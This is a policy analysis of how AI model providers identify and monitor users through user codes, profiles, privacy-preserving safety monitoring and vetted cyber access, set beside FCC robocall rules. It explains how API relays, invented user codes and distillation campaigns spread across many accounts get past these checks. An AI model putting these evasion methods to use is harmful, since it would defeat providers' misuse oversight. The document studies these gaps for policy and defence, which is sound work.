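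Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests several ways to use this position. A wrapper company can require people to open an account, and can warn, slow down or suspend those who keep breaking the rules. It can restrict users to a limited set of prompts or a fixed collection of documents. More ambitious companies can set up a team to review what a classifier flags. Anthropic also advises storing an ID with every API call so that the company can later find a particular conversation in its own systems.

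These are suggestions, and they cost money. A two-person start-up with 200,000 users is unlikely to have a review team.

### How a user code connects the two

User codes let the two companies combine what they know without exchanging names. If one of the twenty users asks repeatedly for help with a biological weapon, the homework company can have OpenAI's warnings about that user's code sent to its investigators or support staff, who can look up the account and read its history.

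The homework company has to attach a code separately for each OpenAI service it uses, because a code sent with a text request does not carry over to the image or voice services. If the company adds a spoken tutor and forgets to attach the code, OpenAI cannot tell the voice users apart.

How a company makes its codes also affects what others can learn from them. If two companies hash the same email address by the same standard method, they get the same code. A model provider could then recognise a person it had blocked in one product when that person uses another. But anyone who obtained the codes could also hash a long list of known email addresses and look for matches, so a plain hash hides a person less well than it appears to. A company can prevent this by adding a secret value before hashing, or by hashing a random internal ID, but the provider could then no longer use the codes to follow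 a misuser from one product to the next.

Anthropic's more detailed version, *User Profiles*, lets a wrapper company or aggregator register the people or companies it serves and attach the right profile to each request. According to the Japanese edition of the instructions, *ユーザープロファイルを作成*, a profile can include a country, a hashed email address, the date the account opened and a real name, all optional. The instructions also distinguish individuals who use a product from companies to which the platform resells Claude. The second category suits aggregators, whose direct customers are often wrapper companies with their own users.

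Anthropic does not verify these details. An honest aggregator can use profiles to show which customer sent a request, but a relay that wants to hide its customers can invent the profiles. OpenAI's codes have the same weakness, since a company could attach a new code to every request and make one frequent misuser look like many users.

### Nineteen misusers and 200 innocent users

Even with good codes, a detector will flag many people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that it catches 95% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would then flag 19 of the homework company's 20 misusers, along with about 200 of its other 199,980 users.

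That makes 219 flagged users, of whom about one in twelve is a misuser. In general, if *p* is the share of users who are misusers, *s* the share of misusers the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent users it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged users who are misusers = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is 0.0001, *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.001, so just under 9% of flagged users are misusers. Misusers are so rare that even a very low error rate among innocent users produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Catching every misuser would raise the share only to 20 out of 220. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about half, with 19 misusers and about 20 innocent users flagged.

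The example favors the detector because it applies the error rate only once to each user. If a classifier instead wrongly flags 0.1% of *requests*, and each innocent user sends 50 questions a month, it will flag nearly 9,800 innocent users at least once that month, assuming the errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, since a pupil writing about the First World War may set off the same alarm repeatedly. The true number would therefore probably be lower, but still too high for a small company to investigate by hand.

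The best way to sort the 219 flagged users is to use information that the detector didn't have. The model provider can read the flagged conversations, if it has kept them, and compare them with attacks it has seen elsewhere. The homework company can check whether a pupil is taking chemistry and whether the question matches the assignment. If the company's check correctly identified 90% of the misusers and cleared 95% of the innocent users, 17 misusers and ten innocent users would remain. The check would miss two more misusers, but most of the users still flagged would be misusers. The gain would be smaller if the homework company only ran a similar classifier on the same text, because the two classifiers would probably make the same mistakes.

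If OpenAI blocked all 219 codes without waiting for such a check, about 200 pupils would lose their tutor. OpenAI cannot reverse a block, so the homework company would have to give any wrongly blocked pupil a new code, and OpenAI would have to trust the company to know which pupils had been wrongly blocked.

Without codes, the model provider cannot tell whether a low, steady rate of alarms comes from 219 people or from one. Pooling users' requests can also create false patterns. If 300 pupils receive the same essay question on the same evening, their requests may look like one person trying 300 variations of a prompt, and someone who really is trying variations can go unnoticed among them.

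The provider can then warn the homework company, which may be able to find the conversations if it stored an ID with each call. If it stored nothing, neither company can identify the people behind the alarms, and the provider has to choose between tolerating the misuse and restricting the whole account. The provider's usage policies govern that choice.

### The objection to keeping conversations

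Monitoring across many requests requires storing what people write, and many customers do not want the model provider to store it. Businesses that Anthropic consulted gave several reasons. Some work under rules that limit who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or information that could move share prices. If another company holds their sensitive data, they may also have to notify all their customers and rewrite contracts. A homework company's users also have reason to object, because they chose to confide in the homework company and may never have heard of the company that runs the model.

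False alarms make the objection stronger. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years instead of 30 days. If its detectors performed like the one in the example, about eleven in twelve flagged users would be innocent, and the records kept longest would mostly be theirs. Any store of private conversations may also attract thieves, as the phone companies' wiretap records did.

The usual assurance that a provider collects little data and guards it closely does not help a law firm that may not show its documents to any outsider. Anthropic, for example, says it has never trained its models on business customers' data without explicit permission, and it deletes unflagged conversations from Covered Models after 30 days. These limits are useful, but the provider still receives the documents.

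OpenAI and Anthropic have since designed systems in which the customer keeps the conversations and the provider's software examines them. OpenAI announced its version, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. In the main form, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In another, OpenAI stores the text encrypted and the customer holds the keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a problem, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it, for example to appeal a restriction, though the exception for images of suspected child abuse still applies.

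Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's 30-day logging rule. Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can store their activity data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends warnings directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped design the system, said it would "keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection".

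Having the customer store conversations and receive the misuse warnings suits a bank well, because its users are mostly its own employees and its security staff have the training and authority to question them. The arrangement suits a public homework service less well. The homework company already had its pupils' conversations, so storing them there protects pupils from the model provider with little further loss of privacy. But somebody at the company would have to investigate each warning, and if the company is careless or is itself misusing the model, the warning goes to the wrong people. OpenAI's design partly guards against this, since OpenAI receives its own signal and can act on it. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems also still cover all traffic from customers temporarily excused from retention.

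Misuse that runs across several companies is harder to detect. If each customer's conversations stay in that customer's own storage, some information still has to leave it before a system can link five stolen accounts to one thief. Both announcements cite misuse across accounts as a reason for keeping data, but neither explains how the software would connect one company's records to another's. Sharing only a category and a severity level would probably not be enough, because two unrelated fraudsters would look the same.

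Wrapper companies may also have to wait longer than banks to use Claude Fable with zero data retention. While Anthropic introduces the new system, it offers this option to eligible customers only for their own internal business applications. Some products built on Claude may extend it to their own eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. AWS says the temporary arrangement on Bedrock ends on 31 December 2026, after which its usual storage resumes.

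## How telephone companies must identify callers and resellers

When a model provider's software flags one of the homework company's users, someone still has to find out who that user is. US telephone companies face the same problem with robocalls, the automated or prerecorded calls that many fraudsters use, because the carrier whose subscriber complains is rarely the company that signed up the caller. In response, the FCC has set rules for every company that handles a call, from the one that sells service to the caller to the one that delivers the call to the victim.

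### The rules in force

As of December 2026 the rules form five layers.

| Layer | Which companies it binds | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Know your customer (KYC) | The originating carrier | Take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, which includes knowing who they are |
| Know your upstream provider (KYUP) | Every company that takes calls from another | Take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the other company is not sending it a high volume of illegal traffic |
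| Robocall Mitigation Database | Every voice company, including resellers | File business details and a plan against illegal calls, and accept calls directly only from companies in the database |
| Traceback | Every voice company | Answer within 24 hours when asked where a suspicious call came from |
| Signed caller ID (STIR/SHAKEN) | Companies with internet-based network equipment | Sign calls, pass the signatures on and check them on arrival |

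According to the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the know-your-customer (KYC) rule lets a carrier choose its own checks as long as they make it harder for customers to place illegal calls. The FCC recommends particular caution with customers who want to call in bulk. The looser know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) rule covers only the company that hands the carrier the call directly, and a carrier does not break it by passing on an occasional scam call.

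The database opened in April 2021. At first only the companies at the two ends of a call had to file, but the FCC later required those in between to file too. Anyone can read the filings, so a carrier can read a company's plan before accepting it as a customer.

Signed caller ID deals with spoofing, in which a caller makes a false number appear on the recipient's screen. Some spoofing is legitimate, as when a business displays its main number on every employee's calls. The system's full name combines two technical standards, Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (STIR) and Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs (SHAKEN). It works as follows:

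1. The originating carrier decides how well it knows its customer and the customer's right to the number, and chooses an attestation level.
2. Its equipment puts the level, the calling number and the carrier's name into a short record and adds a digital signature that only the carrier's private key can produce.
3. The record travels with the call through any carriers in between.
4. The receiving carrier checks the signature with the matching public key. It can then use the attestation when deciding whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

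There are three attestation levels:

- **A (full):** the company put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's right to use the number.
- **B (partial):** the company put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the right to the number.
- **C (gateway):** the company has no relationship with whoever originated the call, for example because the call arrived from abroad.

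To sign calls, a carrier needs a token from the system's administrator, which it uses to get a digital certificate from one of 11 approved authorities. An industry body called the Governance Authority sets the conditions. The signature reliably shows which company vouched for a call, but a carrier can produce a valid one without checking anything. Older, non-internet equipment cannot carry the signature. Resellers without equipment are exempt because they cannot sign calls.

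### One call through every layer

Suppose a fraudster buys service from a small internet-telephony reseller that owns no equipment. He plans to pose as a bank's fraud department and talk people into moving their savings, and his software displays the bank's real number.

Only the reseller deals directly with the fraudster, so only the reseller can ask him for identification. It is less clear whether the know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires it to ask. The rule applies to the company that originates the call, which is the carrier under definitions the FCC has proposed for its call-signing rules only. If the FCC applied those definitions to KYC as well, the carrier would have to vet the reseller, but no company would be directly required to vet the fraudster.

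The carrier that supplies the reseller must find it in the database before accepting its calls, and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the reseller is not sending illegal calls in bulk. The carrier might never notice a fraudster who makes 30 careful calls a day, because so few calls add little to the reseller's volume.

The carrier then signs the call. It can identify its customer, the reseller, but it never assigned the reseller the bank's number, so the call should get a B at most. If the carrier takes the reseller's word that all its numbers are legitimate, it may wrongly sign the call with an A. The FCC found that the carrier Lingo Telecom had relied on this kind of general assurance from the customer behind a 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden's voice.

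If the fraudster had instead used a number that the carrier had assigned to the reseller, an A, the top attestation, could have been correct. The carrier would know its customer, the reseller, and the reseller would have a right to the number, but the carrier still would never have heard of the fraudster. An A on a resold call may therefore mean only that the carrier knows the reseller. According to an industry technical report that the FCC cites, the originating carrier in most such cases "does not know the identity of the ultimate end users".

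An intermediate carrier passes along the call and the signature attached to it. Its own know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) duty covers the originating carrier, not the reseller. The receiving carrier verifies the signature, and its spam-detection software takes the attestation into account, so a wrongly given A-level attestation may help the call get through.

If the victim complains, the Industry Traceback Group, a private body that works under FCC oversight, asks the receiving carrier which company handed it the call, then asks that company the same question, and so on towards the caller. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that each company has 24 hours to answer, and that the FCC cut off eight companies in November for ignoring repeated requests. A trace through four companies could take up to four days. If the call's signature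 survives, it can shorten the trace by identifying the originating carrier.

The trace ends at the reseller, which should be able to supply the fraudster's name. If he signed up with a false name and paid with a prepaid card, investigators have found only the company that accepted him as a customer.

### Evidence that the layers fail

A small number of companies seem to carry most of the illegal traffic. ZipDX, a company that campaigns for stricter robocall rules, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%. The sample was ZipDX's own, so the exact shares may not hold for the whole network. If the traffic is even roughly this concentrated, finding the responsible companies is less difficult than getting other companies to stop dealing with them.

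Carriers do not always act on traceback results, even when traceback works as intended. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC, for example, that other carriers kept taking calls from a company called SK Teleco after repeated tracebacks had shown them that it was a source of scam robocalls.

Attestations have also proved unreliable, though some of the most striking figures are weaker evidence of this than they look. The credit-reporting company TransUnion told the FCC that 89.4% of calls from the ten most prolific originators of robocalls carried an A attestation. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, compiled the ranking. With an A, a provider vouches for the caller's right to use a number, not for the purpose of the call. A fraudster who rents a number legitimately can therefore properly receive an A, and some robocalls, such as appointment reminders, are legal. The figure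 shows that an A is a poor sign of an honest call, but not how many of the attestations were wrong.

Spoofed calls are a better test. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare companies, and more than half had an A or a B. But a carrier that gives a B makes no claim about the number, so the combined figure still overstates the errors. Transaction Network Services, a call-analytics firm, has the clearest evidence, from a study of calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Nobody can have a right to an invalid number, so every A on such a call is a mistake or a lie. Some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their invalid-number calls, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs.

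In consecutive paragraphs of its May notice, the FCC calls a lack of specific rules the "primary cause" of the errors and then calls dishonest companies the "main driver". Clearer rules would help a carrier that misunderstands the levels but not one that ignores them. The figures from Transaction Network Services fit both explanations, since smaller carriers may have less expertise as well as less to lose.

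Neither the database nor the certificates have kept bad companies out. The FCC is investigating whether some people create dummy database filings so that others can start sending illegal calls quickly. The Governance Authority can revoke a company's signing token. It told FCC staff that it had permanently revoked tokens on its own initiative only when companies failed to pay their fees or report their revenue. It has revoked other tokens after the FCC took enforcement action. The Authority said that it had also contacted some companies about improper attestations and that they had corrected the problem.

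Companies that lose access can come back under new names. The Industry Traceback Group reported sets of supposedly separate companies that appeared to be run by the same people. This weakens every safeguard that depends on a company's record, because a new company has no record to check.

### Why a seller might prefer not to look

The FCC believes some companies skip even basic checks because they want the revenue. Numeracle, which sells identity checks for callers, argued that originating carriers earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity" and cannot be trusted to vet their own customers. Numeracle would benefit if carriers had to use outside checkers, but the conflict of interest it describes is real.

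When a reseller sells phone service to a fraudster, checking the fraudster's identity costs the reseller money and may lose it a paying customer, while the victim is probably another company's subscriber. The carrier that supplies the reseller has a similar incentive not to check, because it earns wholesale revenue from every call the fraudster makes. If either company investigates and finds fraud, it has to give up the income or knowingly continue serving the fraudster. Not investigating allows it to say it did not know about the fraud.

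However, if a carrier signs too many bad calls, other carriers may trust its signatures less, and its honest customers may find their calls labelled as spam. This gives a large carrier with millions of subscribers a reason to be careful, but it does little to deter someone who can close one company and open another a month later.

The FCC has asked whether to hold a company accountable if it "knew or should have known" that another company was using its network for illegal calls. This standard would make ignorance a much weaker defence. But the FCC and the industry would have to argue over what a reasonable company should have noticed, which is partly why the FCC has proposed a long list of specific checks.

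### What the FCC proposed in 2026

On 30 April 2026 the FCC adopted a notice on identifying end users, most of which consists of questions rather than firm proposals. It asked whether originating carriers should have to collect every new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government-issued identification number and second telephone number before providing service. For high-volume callers, it suggested that carriers also ask what the calls are for and which internet address they will come from.

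The FCC's proposal for identifying callers is modelled on banking rules. US banks must collect a name, address, identification number and, for individuals, a date of birth before opening an account, and must keep the information for five years after the account closes. The FCC suggested that carriers keep customers' information for four years after they leave, to match the time limit for penalising some illegal calls. It also asked whether carriers should inspect copies of identity documents, and whether a sudden change in calling patterns should trigger a new check.

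The April notice includes a definite proposal to set a base penalty of $2,500 for each illegal call when a carrier breaks the KYC rule. A carrier that failed to vet a customer who then made 10,000 illegal calls would face a starting penalty of $25 million. A per-customer penalty, by contrast, would be the same whether that customer made ten illegal calls or ten million.

The Cloud Communications Alliance, an industry group, asked the FCC to make compliance easier by letting companies rely on KYC checks that others had already made. The FCC declined for the time being, because the arrangement could create a loophole and might be as hard to comply with as the checks themselves. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026), commenters had urged caution before the vote.

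The FCC's KYUP notice, adopted on 20 May, is much more prescriptive. The FCC justified the difference partly by noting that there are far fewer voice providers than retail telephone connections. In April 2026 the database listed 10,872 providers, while the US had 471 million retail connections in June 2024, or roughly 43,000 per provider. Each carrier also takes calls directly from only a small share of the other providers. The FCC expects those providers to understand why a carrier is asking for their records, whereas a small shop buying a phone line may not.

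The proposed rule would replace "reasonable and effective steps" against high volumes of illegal traffic with "affirmative, effective measures" against all illegal calls from an upstream company. Each carrier would have to carry out five kinds of work:

- **Information collection.** The carrier would obtain the company's legal name, real business address, bank details, owners and recent regulatory history, along with copies of its leaders' identity documents. It would also ask whether another carrier had refused the company service.
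- **Compliance review.** The carrier would check that the company had a proper database filing, held a signing token if it claimed to sign calls, and did not appear on certain national-security lists.
- **Verification.** Someone would have to speak to an owner or manager, confirm that the phone numbers and email addresses worked, and look for warning signs such as stock photographs of supposed staff. The carrier would also compare the company with others it had dealt with, in case a banned one had returned under a new name.
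- **Monitoring.** The carrier would analyse the company's calls continuously and watch for new enforcement action or improper attestations.
- **Responsive action.** The carrier would have to refuse or end service if it had no reasonable basis for thinking the company genuine, or had one for thinking it was likely to send illegal calls.

A carrier would do this work before signing or renewing a contract and again whenever new information emerged. It could hire a specialist but would remain responsible for the result, just as it is when it hires a firm to run wiretaps. A reseller that sells to another reseller would also have to vet that buyer, even if neither owned any equipment.

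The FCC recognised that a carrier could use these powers to hurt a competitor, or could cut off an honest company by mistake. It therefore proposed an "objectively reasonable" standard for refusing service, and five business days' notice before ending an existing service. A carrier that met the standard would be protected from liability under communications law for its decision, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. The FCC left open whether to create a formal appeal because it believes companies can settle such disputes themselves, though a small reseller with only one supplier might disagree.

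The May notice also addresses resold calls that get an A from a carrier that does not know the caller. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the proposal would have the company that serves the end user directly choose the attestation level, even if that company is a reseller with no equipment. The carrier would still sign the call but would have to use the level the reseller chose. In the bank-fraud example, the reseller would have to decide whether it knew the fraudster and whether he had a right to use the bank's number.

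This gives the decision to the company best placed to make it, though that company also has a reason to be generous. The FCC would rely partly on penalties to keep resellers honest. Davis Wright Tremaine lists a base penalty of $1,000 for each improperly attested call and $2,500 for each call that breaks the KYUP rule. The proposal is somewhat at odds with the FCC's refusal in April to let companies rely on one another's checks, since the carrier would rely on the reseller's view of the caller. The difference is that the reseller would now have its own duty and face its own penalty.

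The FCC does not appear to have adopted either set of proposals. In its late July notice about the database, it still described both as pending. Under the timetable proposed in May, the KYUP rules could take effect no sooner than 12 months after a final order is published, which now means December 2027 at the earliest.

### Controlling phone numbers and SIM cards

The FCC adopted other robocall rules in November 2026 on who can obtain phone numbers. Internet-telephony companies must make new national-security certifications to get numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. The FCC also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from getting US phone numbers directly, Mack (2026) reports in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*.

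Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, allocates blocks of phone numbers to telephone companies, which may pass some of them to resellers, a practice called sub-allocation. In guidance issued in 2022, Ofcom said it expects a company that passes numbers on to find out who the recipient is and what it wants the numbers for, reassess the risk over time, and respond when someone reports misuse.

Ofcom's guidance resembles KYUP, but it traces phone numbers instead of calls. That helps when a fraudster rents a number through several resellers, because each company that passed it on should know who received it. It can't stop a fraudster from displaying a bank's number, because nobody supplied him with that number. The guidance is also less prescriptive than the FCC's proposed checklist. In March 2026, the FCC asked for better ways to track numbers as they pass between companies.

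Many governments go further and require people to register their SIM cards, the chips that connect mobile phones to a network, under a verified identity. The US does not, but in April the FCC asked what information carriers collect from people who buy prepaid SIM cards, and whether criminals exploit the gaps. One concern is the SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards and can send fraudulent texts in bulk. The FCC also asked how to avoid cutting millions of Americans off from affordable phone service.

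There is little evidence that compulsory registration reduces crime. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reported in 2016 that it had found no empirical evidence of a direct link. Its members have an interest in that conclusion because they have to pay for registration, but governments have produced little evidence against it. Mexico introduced a register in 2009 and abandoned it about three years later, after it failed to help with crimes such as telephone extortion. Crime rates change for many reasons, so Mexico's experience does not prove that registration had no effect. But people can get round a register by using stolen identities or foreign SIM cards, or by paying someone else to sign up.

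Registration requirements mainly burden people who have trouble proving who they are. Hundreds of millions of people worldwide have no official identity document, and they are disproportionately poor. In April 2022 Nigeria blocked outgoing calls on more than 70 million lines not linked to a national identity number. Some of those lines were probably spares or unused, but a person without an identity number could be unable to call a doctor or a customer. Registration can still give police a lead after a crime, at least when the criminal has used a real name.

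### Which layers exist for AI

The know-your-customer (KYC) layer has a partial counterpart in AI, since a model provider can check the holder of an API account and a wrapper company can check its users. The FCC does not let carriers rely on one another's checks, and this rule would be awkward to copy. If a model provider could not rely on the homework company's checks, it would have to check the identity documents of 200,000 pupils itself.

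The nearest equivalent to KYUP is Anthropic's User Profiles, but the details in them are optional and unverified, so they are closer to a form than to an investigation. The FCC's argument about numbers applies well here, because vetting one homework company is far easier than vetting all its users. But vetting companies works best when a few of them are responsible for most of the harm, as seems to be true of robocalls. Vetting could expose a relay that exists to hide its customers, but it would not find the homework company's twenty misusers, because the company itself is honest.

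AI has no public register, like the Robocall Mitigation Database, that a model provider must check before serving a reseller. Setting one up would be fairly cheap. It would mainly let a model provider see that a reseller exists, who owns it and how it claims to prevent misuse, though the dummy filings in the robocall database suggest that someone would have to check the entries.

A rough form of traceback is possible with user codes, if every company on the route has kept its records. Those companies don't have a 24-hour deadline for answering traceback requests, as telephone companies do under FCC rules. The trace also has to begin with the model provider, because a scam email usually carries no record of the model that wrote it. With a scam call, the victim's carrier knows which company delivered it.

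User codes are also the closest equivalent to signed caller ID, but the model provider cannot tell from them whether the wrapper company has seen a user's passport or merely has an email address. The wrapper company could add an attestation that shows this without revealing the user's name. An A might mean that it had verified the user's identity, a B that it had a working payment card, and a C that the request came from another reseller's customer. The model provider could then allow A users more latitude with, say, advanced biology questions. That would give every wrapper company a reason to mark its users A, so the model provider would need to audit some of the claims and penalise companies that made false ones.

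## How model providers identify customers, and how unauthorised resale defeats it

A model provider would have to take the homework company's word that it had checked a pupil's passport. The provider can more easily check the company itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do for some products and models. Providers can learn a good deal about the account holder this way, but rarely much about the people who use the model through that account. A relay exploits this by using an acceptable account holder to serve customers the provider never sees.

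### What an account holder has to prove

According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask for two kinds of verification before it gives access to certain products or models. For business verification, an organisation supplies its legal name, its address and, if asked, a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. OpenAI also wants accurate information about how the organisation uses or plans to use OpenAI's models. For identity verification, a person photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation.

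An organisation that fails verification keeps the access it already had. Verification is therefore required only for particular features, and a reseller that needs just the ordinary models may never have to complete it.

Anthropic asks for much the same documents through Persona, a specialist firm. It is introducing the checks gradually, for "a few use cases" so far, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It may ask customers for the documents when they try to use certain capabilities, or during a routine check.

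If the homework company passes every check, OpenAI knows that the company exists and that the person who applied for it has a genuine passport, but it has not asked for any pupil's name. When the checks were new, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that they verified organisations and were "not individual user verification". OpenAI's current instructions still don't ask organisations to identify their users.

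### Where a customer is and who owns it

Model providers also refuse to serve some countries. Anthropic found that companies from those countries were still getting access, for example through subsidiaries elsewhere. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a place such as China, wherever it operates. This includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions. If a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore business, that business cannot use Claude, even though Singapore is a supported region.

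A model provider can estimate a customer's location from its internet address and payment card. To find out who owns a company, the provider has to search shareholder records, sometimes in several countries, and those records may name another company whose owners it must also look up. Anthropic can reasonably do this for a large direct customer, but not for a business it has never heard of that buys from an aggregator, which buys from a cloud host.

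The Decoder reported that the rule covers more than Anthropic's direct customers. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* noted at the time that Anthropic had not explained how it would enforce the policy with cloud resellers around the world. The country field in Anthropic's user profiles would not help much, because it does not show who owns a company.

### Vetted access to dangerous capabilities

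The strictest checks apply to people who want a model to do things it would refuse to do for the public. For example, security professionals need to find and test ways of breaking into computers, but criminals would ask a model for the same help. Anthropic and OpenAI loosen their safeguards for professionals who can show who they are and what work they do.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

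| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | The same for critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

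The evidence gets harder to fake at each step. An individual who wants Defense Access must provide an ID and describe the work. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. It must also show a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

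Approval covers only an organisation's own systems unless Anthropic gives separate permission to serve customers. Anthropic currently considers two arrangements for serving customers. In a managed service, the organisation's staff use Claude and give the customer a finished report. In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool built on Claude but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, and most wrapper companies sell products of this kind. A company that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

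OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, similarly lets a customer give access only to its own personnel, unless OpenAI consents in writing to the customer sharing or selling the capabilities. The terms for government work exclude resale and customer-facing products. Individuals must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key to log in, which makes an account harder to share with strangers but doesn't reveal who is typing.

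A cloud host cannot approve anyone for Daybreak on OpenAI's behalf. Customers who reach the models through Amazon Bedrock still need OpenAI's approval, so OpenAI knows who this small group of customers are, even though AWS monitors their traffic.

Anthropic also checks the identity of people who use Claude through another company's platform. The platform gives its customer an enrolment link for applying to Anthropic directly. Anthropic then does the identity check, and the platform only has to connect the two accounts. This is the only check described here that clearly covers a reseller's customers.

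| Check | Whom the model provider identifies | Does it reach a reseller's end users? |
|---|---|---|
| Business and identity verification | The organisation, and the person who applies for it | No |
| Anthropic's regional and ownership limits | The account holder | The rule does, but enforcement depends on the reseller |
| Vetted cyber access for internal work | The organisation and its approved staff | The organisation may not serve end users |
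| Anthropic's approval for a managed service or constrained product | The company that offers it | No, but end users cannot prompt the model |
| Anthropic's vetted access through another platform | The platform's customer | Yes, because the customer applies to Anthropic |

Approval for cyber work does not loosen Anthropic's safeguards on biology. A bank's security team with the highest cyber tier gets the same answers about biological viruses as any other Claude customer on the same model. This is sensible because approval for cyber work is no evidence that a customer runs a safe laboratory.

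A determined fraudster could get past any of these programmes. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its extra questions to prevent all misuse, and it uses them alongside its other safeguards. It also found a technical fault in its verification process and had to remove some individuals' access and ask them to reapply. But a fraudster has to deceive a reviewer separately for each account, which is more practical for a spy than for someone trying to supply thousands of customers.

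### The trade in unauthorised access

Relays mostly sell ordinary access, which has the weakest checks. A relay gives each customer a key it generated itself, forwards the customer's requests through one of its pooled accounts and returns the answers. In China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services, people call these businesses "transfer stations".

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude, ChatGPT and other American models. Such sellers advertise openly online and take payment in yuan through ordinary Chinese payment apps. The model accounts they use are registered abroad.

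Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic, tried to measure the market by searching eight days of internet scanning data for servers running relay software. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reported in September that the company had confirmed 10,867. Nearly all of these ran one of two publicly available programs, which probably made them easier to recognise. The count later passed 80,000, though the increase may owe as much to longer searching as to growth in the market. Neither figure measures how many people use relays.

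The relays were spread across 457 different networks, and no hosting company hosted more than about 11% of them. A model provider that blocked every relay at the largest host would miss about nine in ten.

The researchers also examined a group of 304 relays on servers in the US. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, about 13 per relay. Those addresses uploaded roughly 14 terabytes and downloaded more than seven. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4 gigabytes.

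Team Cymru thought the large volume of data sent to Anthropic could point to large-scale automated querying. But its researchers could see only how much data moved and between which addresses, not the prompts or answers, so they could not tell what anyone was using the models for. Ordinary programming could also produce such lopsided traffic, because a programmer's AI assistant often sends the model whole files and the conversation so far, and gets back a few changed lines.

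Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says people buy from relays for cheap access, to get round regional limits and, in some cases, to obtain data for training other models. According to Lawfare, the customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists, as well as smaller resellers who buy in bulk. Most of these people would probably be ordinary customers if they could open their own accounts. But they share accounts with everyone else on the relay, so the model provider cannot tell a student from a fraudster. If the provider closes an account, the relay can move both to another.

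Honest wrapper companies can become part of this trade without knowing it. Willison warns that relay operators look for other people's poorly protected AI applications and send their own customers' requests through them. If the homework company left its tutor open to anyone, a relay operator could resell access to it. The model provider would see unusually heavy use from a verified customer and would bill the homework company for it.

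### Copying a model by asking it questions

The US government's main concern about relays is distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own model, but the leading model providers forbid customers to use their models' answers to build a competitor.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 exchanges per account. If each of the homework company's 200,000 pupils asked 50 questions a month, the company would send 10 million requests a month through a single account. Volume alone is therefore a poor way to tell a distiller from an honest reseller, especially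 if the distiller has thousands of accounts.

An April 2026 memorandum from the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, and previewed steps to help American companies defend themselves, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026).

In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They also said the six companies had spread their requests across model providers' own APIs, cloud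 hosts, aggregators, shared subscriptions and relays so that no single company would see the whole campaign.

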